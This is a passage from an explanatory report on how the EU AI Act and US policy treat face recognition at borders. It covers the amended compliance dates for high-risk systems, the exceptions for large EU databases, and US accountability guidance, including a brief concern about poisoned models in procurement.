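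Walk-through gates may end up in that second group. The Commission's *Biometrics* page gives the example of a corridor that recognises stadium or concert visitors as they walk through. This does not count as remote identification, because the visitors have registered and take part actively. Point 7(d) does not require identification to be remote, so a similar corridor at a border could still be high-risk.

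#### The dates after the 2026 amendment

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

| System | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| A type first sold or put into service on or after 2 December 2027 | From the start |
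| An older type intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, or earlier after a significant design change |
| Part of a large EU database, in service before 2 August 2027 | By 31 December 2030 |
| A gate that only performs 1:1 verification | Probably never, if the draft guidelines stand |

The second row depends on when the first unit of a type reached the market. An agency could therefore buy new units of an old type in 2029 without the new duties applying, "as long as the design of that high-risk AI system remains unchanged". The amendment doesn't specify whether retraining an extractor is a significant design change. If it is, a vendor has a reason to delay replacing an old network, even though Grother advises replacing algorithms regularly.

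The exception for large databases comes from a part of the Act that the amendment did not change. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, AI components of the EU's large IT systems don't have to comply until 31 December 2030 if they were already running before 2 August 2027. The Entry/Exit System is one of these systems, so the central matching service that eu-LISA runs can operate for another four years before Article 15 applies to it. A local watchlist camera of the same age has to comply almost five months earlier.

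Software that screens visa photos can be classed as high-risk even where the same software at a gate is not. The Commission's border-control page gives morphing detection as an example of a high-risk use when it is part of examining a visa application. The law therefore applies stricter duties at one of the points where an accomplice might submit a doctored photo.

### Guidance in the United States

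US general policy on face recognition has nothing as specific as Article 15. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (May 2026) lists testing and validation of face recognition systems among the requirements that Congress may consider, along with ways to require evaluations for federal use. Such evaluations would mostly measure accuracy unless Congress asked for more.

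The same report points agencies to an accountability framework published in 2021 by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. Its four principles are governance, data, performance and monitoring, and the Congressional Research Service considers the framework directly applicable to modern face recognition. Under governance, an agency should define clear roles and give someone the authority to ensure "timely corrections, and sustained oversight". At a checkpoint, this would mean naming the person who approves each model update and can take a suspect network out of service. Under the framework, organisations should also give outsiders information about a system's design and limits, which would support a demand for records of origin.

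Internal rules are less settled. EPIC's *PCLOB Staff Report Recommends TSA’s Facial Recognition Program Remain Voluntary* (2025) summarises a report by staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog. The staff found that the homeland security department's chief privacy officer had not carried out a compliance review of TSA's face recognition, as the department's directive 026-11 required. They could not tell whether the directive was still in force and asked the department to clarify. An American agency that wants protection against poisoned models would be safer putting its requirements in the purchase contract, which binds the vendor whether or not the directive is in force.
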